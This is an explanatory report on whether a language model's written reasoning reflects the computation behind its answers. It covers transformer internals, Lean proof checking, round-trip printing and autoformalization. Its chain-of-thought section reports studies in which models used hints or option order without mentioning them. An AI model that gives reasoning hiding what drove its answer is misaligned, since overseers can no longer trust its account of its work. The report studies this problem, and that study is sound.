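# Tracing a language model's displayed reasoning back to the internal objects it refers to

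## Displayed reasoning, internal objects and the links between them

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. When a user gives it a problem, it usually writes an answer along with *displayed reasoning*, meaning steps that lead up to the answer or an explanation that follows it. A step in a proof stands for a mathematical claim, and readers also tend to take it as a report of what happened inside the model while it worked. Tracing displayed reasoning means finding the thing that a piece of the text refers to, called its *internal object*, and testing whether the connection between them holds.

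The internal object can be one of two very different things. It can be a state inside the network, meaning numbers the model computed as it wrote, or a structured object in a formal system, such as a claim in the language of a proof assistant (a program that checks mathematical proofs). Linking free-form text to a formal object is attractive because a machine can check the object. It takes some care to work out what that check establishes about the text and about the model that wrote it.

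### How a transformer produces text

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network. The model splits its input into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four tokens, according to *PatchLens* (2026), which explains these mechanics for non-experts. The model maps each token to a vector, a long list of numbers, and a stack of layers then revises that vector. Each layer has two parts: attention, which lets one token position use information from others, and a multilayer perceptron, which transforms the vector at each position. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position. The activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, make up its *residual stream*, the model's running state for that token.

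The model studied in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers, each with activations of 4,096 numbers. A single token therefore produces 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 unlabeled numbers, and a written step of twenty tokens produces about 2.6 million.

After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final token position into a score zᵢ for every token i in its vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). It uses the final position because each position in these models can attend only to itself and earlier positions, so only the final one has access to the whole input. A sampling procedure then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities. The program appends that token to the text and runs the model again to get the next.

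Because each token is drawn at random, the printed token may not be the one the model's internal state made most likely. Suppose that after "n is even, so n² is divisible by" a model gives "4" a probability of 0.9 and "8" a probability of 0.05. On average, one run in twenty will print "8", which then becomes part of the input for every later token.

### Chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the series of intermediate steps a model writes before its final answer. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on how it works and contrasts it with implicit reasoning, in which the model reaches the answer within its activations and writes no steps. A transformer's fixed number of layers puts a hard limit on implicit reasoning, because the model can perform only so many operations in sequence before it emits a token, and some problems need more of them as the input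 grows. Writing steps lifts this limit, because each new token brings another full pass through the layers and later passes can use earlier results from the text. Cabannes and colleagues (2024), whose work the survey covers, found attention heads that retrieve these earlier results. In a counting task, such a head attends to "Step 4" when the model writes "Step 5".

So the text can serve as working memory, but its content can also matter very little. Pfau and colleagues (2024) replaced the steps with rows of dots, and the models could still solve complex problems. Bharadwaj (2024) recovered the missing steps from the deeper layers of a model whose text contained only placeholders. Dutta and colleagues (2024) observed a Llama-2 model following the written procedure while also computing an answer directly from the question.

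A model's displayed reasoning sometimes omits what influenced its answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in multiple-choice questions, which changed the models' answers, and the models wrote plausible reasoning that didn't mention the order. Pan and colleagues caution that much of the research on internal mechanisms relies on toy models and synthetic data, but the evidence for these omissions is less fragile. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) summarizes work by Chen and colleagues (2025), who also found that models frequently used a hint in the prompt without mentioning it. However, it also cites Emmons and colleagues (2025), who found that a chain of thought tends to reflect the model's reasoning when the model needs it to perform well.

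### Types, propositions and proofs in Lean

Lean is a proof assistant. Its users write definitions, claims and proofs in a formal language, and the program checks them. Every expression in that language has a *type*, a declared kind. For example, 2 + 2 has the type of natural numbers, while 2 + 2 = 4 has the type `Prop`, the type of propositions. Imperial College London's *Types and terms* points out that 2 + 2 = 5 also has the type `Prop`, since propositions can be false. A *typed statement* is a claim in such a language. Lean rejects a statement whose types do not fit, such as the claim that the proposition 2 + 2 = 4 is an even number, but a statement whose types fit can still be false.

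Lean treats each proposition p as a type whose members are the proofs of p, as *Propositions and Proofs* in Theorem Proving in Lean 4 explains. This is simpler than adding a separate type of proofs for each proposition. The notation t : p means that the term t is a proof of p, just as n : ℤ means that n is an integer. An implication p → q is the type of functions that turn any proof of p into a proof of q, so inferring q from p → q and p is ordinary function application. A false proposition is a type with no members. Checking a proof therefore means checking that a term has the required type, which can be done mechanically.

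A small part of Lean, the *kernel*, does this checking. People rarely write the kernel's terms by hand. They write in a richer syntax and use *tactics*, which are small programs that assemble proofs. A stage called elaboration then turns the result into the kernel's simpler core language, as The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* describes. The kernel checks the finished term wherever it came from, so a bug in a tactic cannot make it accept a false theorem. Designers call this property the de Bruijn criterion, and *What is the kernel?* explains that it is appealing because one need only trust a small checker to believe a proof. Lean's interface also keeps links from displayed text back to the kernel's terms, and user-interface research calls such a display a *presentation*.

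A language model can also write the proof, with precautions. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* groups unreviewed AI-generated proofs with malicious ones. For high-risk cases, it recommends a tool that builds the proof in a sandbox, replays it through the kernel and compares the proved statement with a trusted copy.

### The even-number step

Take the step "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4". In Lean, with its mathematical library Mathlib, the step and a proof of it look like this:

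```lean
theorem step (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 := by
  obtain ⟨k, hk⟩ := h
  exact ⟨k ^ 2, by rw [hk]; ring⟩
```

The typed statement is the first line up to `:=`. It declares n an integer, adds a hypothesis h that n is even, and concludes that 4 divides n². By definition, `Even n` means that n = r + r for some r, as LeanSearch's *Mathlib.Algebra.Group.Even* records, and `4 ∣ n ^ 2` means that n² = 4c for some integer c. The other two lines prove the statement by taking a k with n = k + k and supplying c = k², which works because (k + k)² = 4k².

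If the conclusion becomes "so n² is divisible by 8", the statement `8 ∣ n ^ 2` still type-checks in Lean under the same hypothesis, but it is false. For n = 2, the square is 4, which lies strictly between 8 · 0 and 8 · 1 and so fails the divisibility test in *Parity and divisibility*, a chapter of a Lean textbook. The error is easy to miss because the claim is true whenever 4 divides n, as with n = 4 and n = 8.

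The word "integer" does not appear in the English sentence, so a translator has to choose a type for n. If n is a real number, every n is "even" (take r = n/2) and 8 divides every n² (take c = n²/8). The false variant is then a theorem, even though `Even n` and `8 ∣ n ^ 2` are written exactly as before.

### Four links

The typed statement is the same whether or not a model ever writes about it, and anyone can look up the definition of `Even`. A network state exists only during one run of one model, and researchers have to infer what its numbers mean because nobody defined them. One tool for this is the natural language autoencoder (NLA), described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). It pairs a model that turns an activation into text with another that rebuilds the activation from that text.

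Four links connect the sentence, the two kinds of object and the answer.

| Link | From | To | Question about the even-number step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fidelity | sentence | typed statement | Does the Lean statement say what the sentence said? |
| Proof | typed statement | truth | Does the kernel accept a proof of the statement? |
| Presence | sentence | network state | Does some activation carry the information that 4 divides n²? |
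| Use | network state | answer | Did the model rely on that activation to reach its answer? |

Any of these can hold while another fails. If a translator renders the false sentence "so n² is divisible by 8" as `8 ∣ n ^ 2` over the integers, fidelity holds but the proof fails, which exposes the error. If the translator writes 4 in place of 8, or makes n a real number, the resulting statement can be proved even though it is not faithful to the original, and Lean's blue check marks appear beside a false step. A translation that corrects an error in the original sentence without indicating the change is called a *silent repair*.

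*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) studied *autoformalization*, the machine translation of ordinary prose into a formal language. In one test, changing a 45 to a 51 made a valid step invalid. The translation model Kimina had made the variable x a real number in the original, but it made x a natural number in the altered version. The hypothesis 3ˣ = 5 then had no solution. Since any conclusion follows from an impossible hypothesis, the formal version of the invalid step was provable.

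A correct sentence can also be translated into the wrong formal statement. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) compares three Lean versions of the theorem that a continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. One is right. Another omits the condition that the set is non-empty, which makes it false. The third swaps the quantifiers, so it means only that for each point y some point x has a value at least as large, which is trivially true because x can be y. Current translation pipelines accept all three. The guidelines in the Lean community's *Did you prove it?* describe an extreme case, in which a complicated statement is named `TheRiemannHypothesis` but is not the Riemann hypothesis. The kernel would check a proof of that statement as strictly as a proof of the real hypothesis.

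A model can also hold information internally without using it. To work out step by step who the mother of a certain song's performer is, a model must first retrieve the performer. According to Pan and colleagues, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that LLaMA-2 models reliably recalled the intermediate item in two-hop questions like this one but often failed to apply it to the second hop. With the even-number step, it is even easier to mistake presence for use. A *probe*, a small classifier that reads a given piece of information from activations, might find "divisible by 4" merely because the words "even" and "4" are in the text. Evidence that the model uses the information requires an *intervention*, in which the experimenter changes the activation during a run and observes whether the answer changes.

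Checking a displayed step in Lean doesn't show whether the model used that step to reach its answer, because the check doesn't examine the model. Suppose the model writes that n² is divisible by 4, the translation is exact and the kernel accepts the proof. If the prompt also contained a hint that gave away the final answer, the model may have taken the answer from the hint. A false step can also produce the model's answer, as when the model mistakenly prints "8", calculates with 8 and arrives at a wrong answer.

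*Typed Chain-of-Thought* (Perrier, 2025) shows how easily the links between displayed reasoning and internal objects can be confused. Perrier has GPT-5 write arithmetic steps in a typed format, and calls a successful conversion into a well-typed proof a "strong, verifiable certificate of its computational faithfulness". To support this claim, Perrier compares the typed programs with the model's prose reasoning and finds that at least half of the operations match in 81% of certified runs. But the model wrote both texts, so their agreement cannot show what computation produced the answer. Perrier acknowledges that the traces do not necessarily drive the underlying model. Passing the type check was associated with correct answers in the experiment, but that result only concerns whether the arithmetic was right.

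### Fidelity and faithfulness

Some of the trouble comes from the word "faithful", which the literature applies to both translations and models. Cornish and colleagues call a translation faithful when the formal statement has the same logical meaning as the sentence, including any errors. Under the instructions in *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026), judges likewise ignore whether the statement is true or its proof succeeds, and they may answer "not decidable" where the original wording is genuinely ambiguous. *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?* (2026) extends the word to whole proofs, which must reach the conclusion in the same way as the original argument. If the original proof squares n = 2k, a formal proof that uses the remainders of n modulo 4 would establish the right theorem but would not be faithful in this sense.

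In a model, faithfulness concerns where the answer came from. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) describes this using a prompt P, a chain of thought C and an answer A. Reasoning is faithful when the prompt influences the answer through the chain (P → C → A), and unfaithful when the prompt's influence bypasses the chain (P → A).

Here, *fidelity* means that a typed statement has the same meaning as the original sentence. *Faithfulness* means that displayed reasoning reflects the computation that produced the answer, which requires both presence and use. Faithfulness also applies to explanations that a model writes after its answer. These cannot have contributed to the answer, but they can still describe correctly or incorrectly how the model reached it.

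## How a proof assistant keeps displayed text linked to its objects

Tracing a piece of text to its object is routine in a proof assistant. A Lean user can point at any part of a formula on the screen and look up its type, its definition and the details the display leaves out. The way Lean produces the text makes this possible.

### Presentations

Nawrocki, Ayers and Ebner (2023), in *An Extensible User Interface for Lean 4*, define a presentation as a visual or textual display D that is linked to the object X it displays. They take the idea from earlier work by Ciccarelli. The link lets a user act on X by clicking on D.

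Nawrocki and colleagues illustrate what happens without such a link by imagining Alice and Bob working on a proof at a blackboard. Bob swaps x and y in a product x · y of elements of a ring R, a structure with addition and multiplication. Alice objects that nobody has shown R to be commutative, so x · y may differ from y · x. Bob can then point at R and ask what else they know about it. If a proof assistant takes Alice's place, Bob gets an error message that it could not synthesize an instance of `CommRing` for R, meaning that it found nothing to establish that R is a commutative ring. When this message is plain text, Bob has to copy R into a separate command and rerun the search with more detailed output. Nawrocki and colleagues write that the text has "forgotten" the details of the failure. The program had those details in memory when it produced the message but didn't attach them.

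Lean 4's *infoview*, a pane beside the text editor, displays the statements still to prove along with any messages. Every expression it displays, and every part of an expression, stores a reference to the term it came from. The ProofWidgets library extends this to graphical output, so a user can also view a statement as a diagram whose labels are clickable expressions.

### From source text to a term

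Lean first parses the source text into a syntax tree, which records how the symbols group together. For `4 ∣ n ^ 2`, the tree has `∣` at the top, with `4` on one side and `n ^ 2` on the other. Elaboration then turns the tree into a term of the core language. The elaborator fills in implicit arguments, finds the right definitions for the types involved, resolves ambiguous notation and inserts conversions between types. For the conclusion of the even-number statement, it builds this term:

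```lean
@Dvd.dvd ℤ _ (@OfNat.ofNat ℤ 4 _)
  (@HPow.hPow ℤ ℕ ℤ _ n (@OfNat.ofNat ℕ 2 _))
```

`Dvd.dvd` is the function written `∣`, and `HPow.hPow` is the one written `^`. `@` means that all of a function's arguments appear, including those a user would normally leave out. The underscores stand for *instances*, which supply the definitions of divisibility, powers and numerals for these types. The source doesn't mark the types of the two numerals, but 4 is an integer and 2 is a natural number, because this power operation takes natural-number exponents. The hypothesis `Even n` becomes `@Even ℤ _ n`, where the instance supplies the addition in n = r + r.

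If n were a real number instead of an integer, the text would stay the same, but the term would have ℝ in place of every ℤ.

A *coercion* is a conversion that Lean inserts between types. The even-number statement needs none, because n is already an integer. If n were a natural number and the claim were still about integers, Lean would convert n and display the result as `4 ∣ ↑n ^ 2`. The arrow doesn't show the target type, so a conversion to the real numbers looks the same. Pu (2025) asked on Lean's discussion forum, in *pretty printing that preserves types*, how to keep this information in printed text, and another user pointed to an option that prints the types of coercions.

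### From the term back to text

According to Lean's documentation, Lean displays a term by using a component called the *delaborator* to turn it back into surface syntax. The delaborator leaves out some implicit information and restores notation where possible. It also tags parts of the syntax with references to the parts of the term they display.

A tag must identify a specific part of a term. Lean applies functions to one argument at a time, so every application has two children, the function (numbered 0) and the argument (numbered 1). A path of these numbers leads from the whole term to any part of it. Lean stores the path as a single number by putting a 1 in front and reading the digits in base 4. The leading 1 prevents different paths from getting the same number. Base 4 is enough because a term has at most three direct children, and the remaining digit, 3, stands for a term's type.

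The path to the numeral 4 in `4 ∣ n ^ 2` goes first to the function, which is `Dvd.dvd` applied to its first three arguments, and then to the last of those arguments. These steps are 0 and 1, which gives 101 in base 4, or 16 + 0 + 1 = 17. The same calculation gives the other positions.

| Displayed text | Path | Position | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| `4 ∣ n ^ 2` | none | 1 | `Prop` |
| `4` | 0, 1 | 17 | ℤ |
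| `n ^ 2` | 1 | 5 | ℤ |
| `n` | 1, 0, 1 | 81 | ℤ |
| `2` | 1, 1 | 21 | ℕ |

The first argument of `Dvd.dvd`, the hidden ℤ, also has a position (257), but no displayed text corresponds to it. A user can find it by asking for the explicit form of the whole expression.

To support hovering, Lean sends the infoview the printed text, along with each tagged piece's position and a record of its meaning. When the user hovers over the `2`, the infoview sends the stored reference to the language server, a separate program that holds the actual terms. The server looks up the term and its local context, which includes declarations such as `n : ℤ`, then infers the type and returns `ℕ`. It does this only on request, because working out and printing the type of every part in advance would be slow.

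The server can even run on a different computer. Its collection of known theorems and definitions can take up several gigabytes, so the infoview holds references instead of copies. If the infoview stops sending regular signals that it is still running, the server eventually frees the objects these references point to, and any text left on the screen is no longer linked to them.

Nawrocki and colleagues also use this link to let a user select part of a formula and have Lean suggest a proof step that applies to just that part. The infoview can also highlight what a step changed. In the proof of the even-number step, `rw [hk]` replaces n with k + k, and the infoview can mark k + k as new because it compares the terms themselves.

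### The round-trip test

Text copied out of the infoview loses the reference, so it has to identify the term by itself. To check whether it can, a *round-trip test* prints the term, parses and elaborates the resulting text, and compares the result with the original term.

Lean can't always recover an expression from the text it ordinarily displays. Bhat (2022), in *Is code displayed at the infoview guaranteed to be well-typ?*, copied an expression from the infoview and found that Lean rejected it with a type error. Leonardo de Moura of the Lean team replied that Lean doesn't guarantee it can elaborate displayed terms again. Nowak (2025), in *pp.analyze for summation notation*, gives the example of a statement that the values of i for i in `Fin 3` (the numbers 0, 1 and 2) add up to 3. Lean displays it as `∑ i, ↑i = 3`. This omits `Fin 3`, so a reader can't tell which numbers the sum covers,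 and Lean doesn't recover the original statement from it either.

Printing more detail makes the round trip safer. With the option `pp.all`, which prints everything, different terms should always produce different text and the round trip should succeed, according to the documentation. This makes the text longer, and Bhat's expression, which passed the type check in this form, became "gargantuan". Another option, `pp.analyze`, is meant to add only the annotations that Lean needs. In the discussion that Glöckle (2024) started in *pretty print for elaborator input?*, Kyle Miller suggested this option but warned that it isn't perfect. Lean's documentation calls it "neither sound nor complete", since it can omit necessary annotations and add unnecessary ones. Nowak's example failed with this option switched on.

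A presentation avoids much of this trade-off. Its stored reference identifies the term, so the text can be short and even ambiguous without breaking the link. But the reader can still misunderstand the text, which matters when it states a theorem that someone wants to rely on.

### When a correct theorem looks like a different one

Pollack (1997), in *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, considers someone who receives a file that supposedly contains a formal proof of Fermat's last theorem. Pollack separates two questions. The first, "Is it a theorem?", is whether the file contains a valid derivation, which a small, well-understood checker can settle. The second, "What theorem is it?", is whether the formal statement means what its author claims. A machine can't settle the second question because the claimed meaning is informal. A person has to read the statement and all the assumptions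 and definitions it depends on, but not the proof.

The reader sees a string of characters, whereas the checker works on a tree. Pollack argues that unless we understand how the two correspond, we have no reason to believe anything the checker reports, however reliably it handles trees. He therefore wants every proof checker to have an official syntax that it can both parse and print, though convenient notation can exist alongside it.

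Wiedijk (2012), in *Pollack-inconsistency*, named failures of this correspondence. In a 2017 mailing-list exchange with Ken Kubota, the developer of the proof checker R0, Mark Adams distinguished two properties from Wiedijk's paper that people often confuse. A parser and printer are *well-behaved* if they satisfy the round-trip property, parse(print(t)) = t for every term t. A system is *Pollack-consistent* if nobody can derive a contradiction by assuming that formulas with the same printed form are equal. In a consistent logic, a well-behaved parser and printer guarantee Pollack-consistency. If t and u print identically, then t = parse(print(t)) = parse(print(u)) = u, so assuming they are equal adds nothing.

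Adams, in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics*, constructs a failure in HOL Light, a proof assistant that writes `?` for "there exists" and `!` for "for all". HOL Light lets a programmer give a variable any name, including one with spaces and symbols in it. Adams creates a number variable whose entire name is `!y. y` and proves that some x equals it. This is trivially true, because x can be that variable. HOL Light then displays the theorem as follows:

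```text
|- ?x. !y. y = x
```

A reader sees the claim that some number x equals every number y, which is false because 0 and 1 are different. The kernel correctly proved a different, true statement that looks the same when displayed. If we assume that the two formulas are equal, the proof of the true one also proves the false one. This leads to a contradiction, so HOL Light is not Pollack-consistent.

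Adams describes a second problem, which can occur even with ordinary names. The versions of HOL Light that Adams examined never printed type annotations. HOL Light can prove that any two elements x and y of a one-element type are equal, but these versions would display the theorem as `!x y. x = y`, which looks like a claim about all types. For further examples, Adams refers to Wiedijk's paper, which covers HOL Light, Isabelle, Coq and Mizar.

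Constructing the first example by hand takes effort, and a malicious user is the obvious person to do it. Adams points out that a badly written automatic proof routine could also generate odd variable names by accident, and these could survive into the final theorem. Printing the full internal form would expose such problems but would be harder to read. In Adams's example, the statement that x < y implies x ≤ y for all natural numbers takes one line in ordinary notation and six in HOL Light's primitive syntax.

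### Proving that the types survive

Recent work on Isabelle shows how much one can prove about printing a term and reading it back. *Just Type It in Isabelle!* (Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2026) starts with a pair (c, d) of constants that could each have any type, but that both have type α in this pair. If Isabelle prints only "(c, d)", type inference gives the two components unrelated types when the text is read back, and the requirement that their types match is lost. The printer has to add annotations to prevent this, but few enough that people can still read the result.

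They define a *correct printing* of a term t as a partly annotated term s with the same content, from which type inference can recover only the full typing of t. To find one, they analyze a simplified version of an algorithm by Smolka, Blanchette and colleagues. The original algorithm was designed for Sledgehammer, which writes Isabelle proofs automatically and so must print text that Isabelle can read.

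The algorithm starts with every possible annotation. Separately, it erases all the types and infers the most general ones, which for the pair gives c the type β and d the type γ. It then deletes annotations one by one, as long as β and γ each still occur in the inferred type of some annotated position. One annotation on the whole pair is enough, because the pair's inferred type, β × γ, contains both. Separate annotations on c and d are also enough, and then neither can be deleted. The algorithm may therefore stop with one annotation or two, depending on the order of deletion.

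This works because the original typing comes from the general one by substituting types for β and γ. An annotation at a position where β occurs fixes the type that replaces β, and once every such variable is fixed, only one typing remains. If a variable is left uncovered, substituting a fresh type for it gives a second valid typing, so the text is ambiguous. Kappelmann and colleagues use this to prove that the algorithm always returns a correct printing and that removing any further annotation would make the printing incorrect. Finding an optimal set of annotations is NP-hard, so the algorithm only guarantees a set that it can't shrink further.

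Such proofs were needed in practice. In the Isabelle2025-2 release, an optimization wrongly dropped the annotation and printed the pair as "(c, d)". Kappelmann and colleagues fixed this error, but their theorems leave out the optimizations, so they don't yet cover the code that caused it.

An AI agent running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the Isabelle versions of the proofs, and the researchers wrote no Isabelle code. The same group later published a refined version as *Type Annotations with Roundtrip Property* (2026). In a separate experiment, the agent drafted its own specification and proofs on paper. A human reviewer noticed that its first definition of minimality allowed a choice of values that made the claim trivially true. Pollack's question about which theorem someone has proved therefore applies even to a theorem about printing.

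### Passing the round trip and still misreporting

R0's test suite applies the round-trip test to entire proofs. Kubota explains in a February 2017 exchange that the suite runs all the proofs, then uses the printed output as input for a second run. It stops if a proof fails or the two outputs differ.

Adams replied that even a perfect result would leave a gap. Suppose the printer writes "false" for true and "true" for false, and the parser makes the same swap when it reads. Let σ be the operation that exchanges true and false throughout a term. The printer applies σ before printing normally, and the parser applies σ after parsing normally. The round trip then gives

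σ(parse(print(σ(t)))) = σ(σ(t)) = t,

so every term comes back intact, and no two terms share a printed form. The system is well-behaved and Pollack-consistent, yet it misleads anyone who reads its output with the usual meanings. Nothing here depends on truth values. A printer and parser that both exchanged 4 and 8 would display the correct even-number theorem as `8 ∣ n ^ 2` and would pass as well.

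Adams calls the missing property faithfulness and admits that its definition is somewhat vague. This report groups it with fidelity because it concerns whether a text and a formal object have the same meaning. Kubota understood it as a ban on removing or redefining definitions, but Adams replied in June 2017 that the term didn't mean this. Kubota later implemented the swap in R0, where it works only if the user turns that ban off. Such a ban stops someone from changing what "true" refers to halfway through, but it can't establish that the name was right to begin with.

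The Isabelle theorems don't close this gap either. They concern type annotations and assume that the rest of the term prints under the right names. A stored reference also doesn't close it, because a link can lead to the right term while the text beside it misdescribes that term. A round-trip test shows that no information was lost, but it doesn't check the meanings of the words and symbols, which a reader depends on to understand the text correctly.

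### What free-form text lacks

In the infoview, the object exists before its display. A known program computes the text from the object and links the two by recording which part of the text came from which part of the term and keeping the reference. Types don't create this link. In the example with Alice and Bob, R was properly typed throughout, but the error message about it was still not linked to it. Once the link exists, types specify exactly what it leads to. Lean also protects the link by checking stored type information whenever the infoview uses a reference.

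Suppose a language model writes in English that n is even, so n² is divisible by 4. The model didn't print this sentence from a Lean term, because none existed. If autoformalization later produces a Lean term from the sentence, the sentence still isn't a display of that term in the sense that Nawrocki and colleagues define, because the term came from the sentence.

A round-trip test is still possible, but it is weaker here than in Lean. Suppose the model had written the false version with 8, and the translator treated n as a real number. A second translator could turn the resulting theorem back into "n is even, so n² is divisible by 8", because English doesn't normally mention the type. The original sentence would come back word for word, even though the Lean statement is true and the original claim about integers is false. Lean can print the type with `pp.all` when needed, but the English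 sentence never contained it.

For states inside the network, however, a known program does compute the text from an earlier object, because the model calculates the probabilities for each token from its activations. Engineers can save those activations and store a reference from every word to the numbers used to compute it. Such a reference would be as exact as any in Lean, but it would lead to thousands of unlabeled numbers. The delaborator can tag `2` with position 21 because the term has separate parts with defined meanings, whereas the model has no comparable rule for which part of an activation the phrase "divisible by 4" displays. Random sampling also means that the activations don't fully determine which words appear. An NLA applies a round-trip test to these states by rebuilding an activation from its description, so errors that its two models share could go unnoticed, as with Adams's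 printer and parser.

If the model writes its step directly in Lean, the elaborator can link every part of that text to a term, just as it does for a human author. But the elaborator has no access to the model's activations, so writing the step in Lean instead of English does not change the link between the text and the network's state.

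## Turning a free-form reasoning step into a typed statement

When a model writes "n is even, so n² is divisible by 4" in English, a person or program still has to turn the sentence into a Lean term. Until recently, people did this. Jana, Kale and colleagues (2025) note in *PROOFBRIDGE* that Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad only after people had translated the problems into Lean by hand. Language models now do much of the translation. Most of the work is deciding what the text claims, which comes before writing any Lean code.

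### From a sentence to a lemma

Here is a slightly longer version of the even-number step: "Let n be an even integer. Its square is divisible by 4, and hence so is n² + 4."

The translator first splits the text into minimal claims. Punctuation is unreliable for this, because the second sentence makes two claims and a period can also be a decimal point. *Safe* (Liu, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to split the text and forbids it to change the wording, even where the text is wrong. It falls back on periods and line breaks only when its program cannot parse the model's output. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026), a system that checks students' proofs, defines a minimal claim more exactly, as one antecedent, one consequent and the evidence that connects them.

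The translator also has to decide what each pronoun and symbol refers to. Here "its" means n, and "so is" means "is divisible by 4". LeanSide resolves these references before it splits the text, while the surrounding sentences are still in place. Symbols also need types, and the choice of type can change an expression's value. In Lean, 1/3 is 0 if 1 and 3 are natural numbers, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Translating Informal Proofs into Formal Proofs Using a Chain of States*.

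"Let n be an even integer" is a declaration. It sets up the argument and leaves nothing to prove, whereas an assertion derives something new. LeanSide recognizes five kinds of declaration: introducing a variable, stating the goal, announcing a strategy, repeating a known fact and declaring the proof complete. Declarations are common in model-written text too. Cornish and colleagues classified 15% of the steps in model-written solutions (2,298 of 15,082) as declarative and left them out of their tests.

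The next step is to identify what each claim follows from. "Hence" ties n² + 4 to the claim just before it, but connecting words can also refer to earlier reasoning, as did the first of two uses of "Hence" in a single step by one LeanSide user. Cornish and colleagues had GPT-5.2 turn each solution into a graph of dependencies. They checked 210 steps by hand and found the graph correct for every grade-school step and for 94% to 97% of the steps from three harder sets.

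Only now does the translator write Lean, with one lemma for each assertion:

```lean
lemma claim1 (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) : 4 ∣ n ^ 2 := by sorry

lemma claim2 (n : ℤ) (h : Even n) (h1 : 4 ∣ n ^ 2) :
    4 ∣ n ^ 2 + 4 := by sorry
```

The word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof. Lean provisionally accepts the lemma, so its statement can be checked before the proof is written. The second lemma takes the first claim as its hypothesis `h1`, so proving it shows only that the second claim follows from the first. The translation prompt in *Efficient Test-Time Optimization for Multi-Agent Proof Autoformalization* (2026) requires this layout, with exactly one lemma containing exactly one `sorry`, and earlier steps appearing only as hypotheses.

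Lean then compiles the statements. If one fails, the program returns the error message to the model, which tries again. Running the compiler is worthwhile because language models are much less reliable than it is at predicting whether Lean will accept code, according to *MathAdv* (2026). Finally, a prover tries to replace each `sorry` with a proof. Section 1 gave a proof of the first lemma, and the second is immediate because 4 divides both n² and 4.

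### The false version

If we replace every 4 with 8, the step becomes, "Its square is divisible by 8, and hence so is n² + 8." Both lemmas still compile, but the first is now false, so the prover will fail on it. The second is still true, because 8 divides n² + 8 whenever it divides n².

That failure settles nothing by itself, because provers also fail on true statements. Cornish and colleagues therefore have the prover attempt the negation as well, which here asks for an even n whose square 8 does not divide:

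```lean
example : ∃ n : ℤ, Even n ∧ ¬ 8 ∣ n ^ 2 :=
  ⟨2, ⟨1, by norm_num⟩, by norm_num⟩
```

The proof supplies the counterexample n = 2. A step can now be proved, refuted or left undecided. The check also locates the error in the first claim. The final claim is false too, since n² + 8 = 12 when n = 2, but it follows validly from the first.

A compiler catches only some mistranslations. *StepFun-Formalizer* (Wu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a customer who needs at least 550 donuts, sold in boxes of twelve at $7.49 a box. The cheapest order is 46 boxes, for $344.54. The translation model Kimina wrote a statement that required the number of donuts to be at least 550 and a multiple of 12, but priced each donut at $7.49, so the cheapest order became 552 donuts for $4,134.48. The statement also did not declare the cost a real number, which caused a type error. Fixing the type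 would have made the statement compile with the price still wrong.

Wu and colleagues trained a model to list the concepts in a problem and match each to a Lean object before writing code. In 2025 its first attempt was provably equivalent to a human translation for 40.5% of the problems in one benchmark and 26.7% in another. The strict equivalence test will have missed some good translations. The benchmarks also used whole problems, which are usually harder to translate than single steps.

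### Formalizing each step of a chain of thought

Liu and colleagues built Safe to pick the best of several solutions that a model has written to the same problem. For each step in a solution, GPT-4o writes a Lean theorem that would justify the step, and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 tries to prove it. In one problem, a shirt was priced at $14.40 after a 60% discount, and the model wrote, "So, the original price of the shirt was $36." The theorem for this step assumes that the sale price is 14.40 and equals 0.4 times the original price, and concludes that the original price is 36.

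Neither assumption appears in the step. The translator took both from the question and worked out that "60% off" means multiplying by 0.4. A mistake in either assumption would change what the proof establishes, even if the translator copied the conclusion exactly.

Safe gives every step one of four labels: no check needed, formalization failed, proved, or not proved. The translator decides which steps need no check. It may skip simple and intuitive steps, but the prompt requires it to formalize every numerical operation. Safe allows up to three attempts at a translation and sixteen at a proof.

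Liu and colleagues ran this on solutions by Llama 3.1 to 500 competition problems. Of 43,652 steps, 30,809 (70.6%, though they report 72.2%) became Lean statements that compiled. The prover proved 25,017 of these statements, or 81.2%, so 57% of all steps ended with a proof. GPT-4o-mini judged that 80.9% of the statements matched their steps well and 18.6% matched poorly. The well-matched statements are not necessarily the ones that were proved, since a mistranslation can be easy to prove.

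A step may go unproved because it is wrong, because the translation is bad, or because the prover is too weak. Whether Safe proved a step was only modest evidence about the solution. Of the steps it proved, 56.7% belonged to a solution with the right final answer, compared with 40.4% of the steps it could not prove.

Safe therefore judges a solution by its whole sequence of labels instead of rejecting it when one step fails. A small neural network turns the labels into a score, which Safe combines with the score from a process reward model, a model trained to rate reasoning steps. On a set of 500 competition problems, with five Llama 3.1 solutions to choose from for each, the combination picked a correct one 60.0% of the time, compared with 58.1% for the best reward model alone. Better translators and provers would make an unproved step more informative, but Safe would still need something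 like the test of the negation to tell a false statement from a true one that is hard to prove.

### Translating states before tactics

Wang and colleagues start from a complete written proof of a theorem that already has a formal statement. They observe that prose mostly states what has been established so far and skips the small justifications, while a Lean script lists the tactics, and the intermediate results appear only in the infoview. Translating prose directly into tactics therefore requires information that the prose barely contains.

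Their method translates the *states* first. A state consists of the current hypotheses and the goal, separated by the symbol ⊢. The proof "Write n = 2k. Then n² = 4k², which is divisible by 4" gives this chain:

```text
n : ℤ, h : Even n                                  ⊢ 4 ∣ n ^ 2
n k : ℤ, hk : n = k + k                            ⊢ 4 ∣ n ^ 2
n k : ℤ, hk : n = k + k, hs : n ^ 2 = 4 * k ^ 2    ⊢ 4 ∣ n ^ 2
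no goals
```

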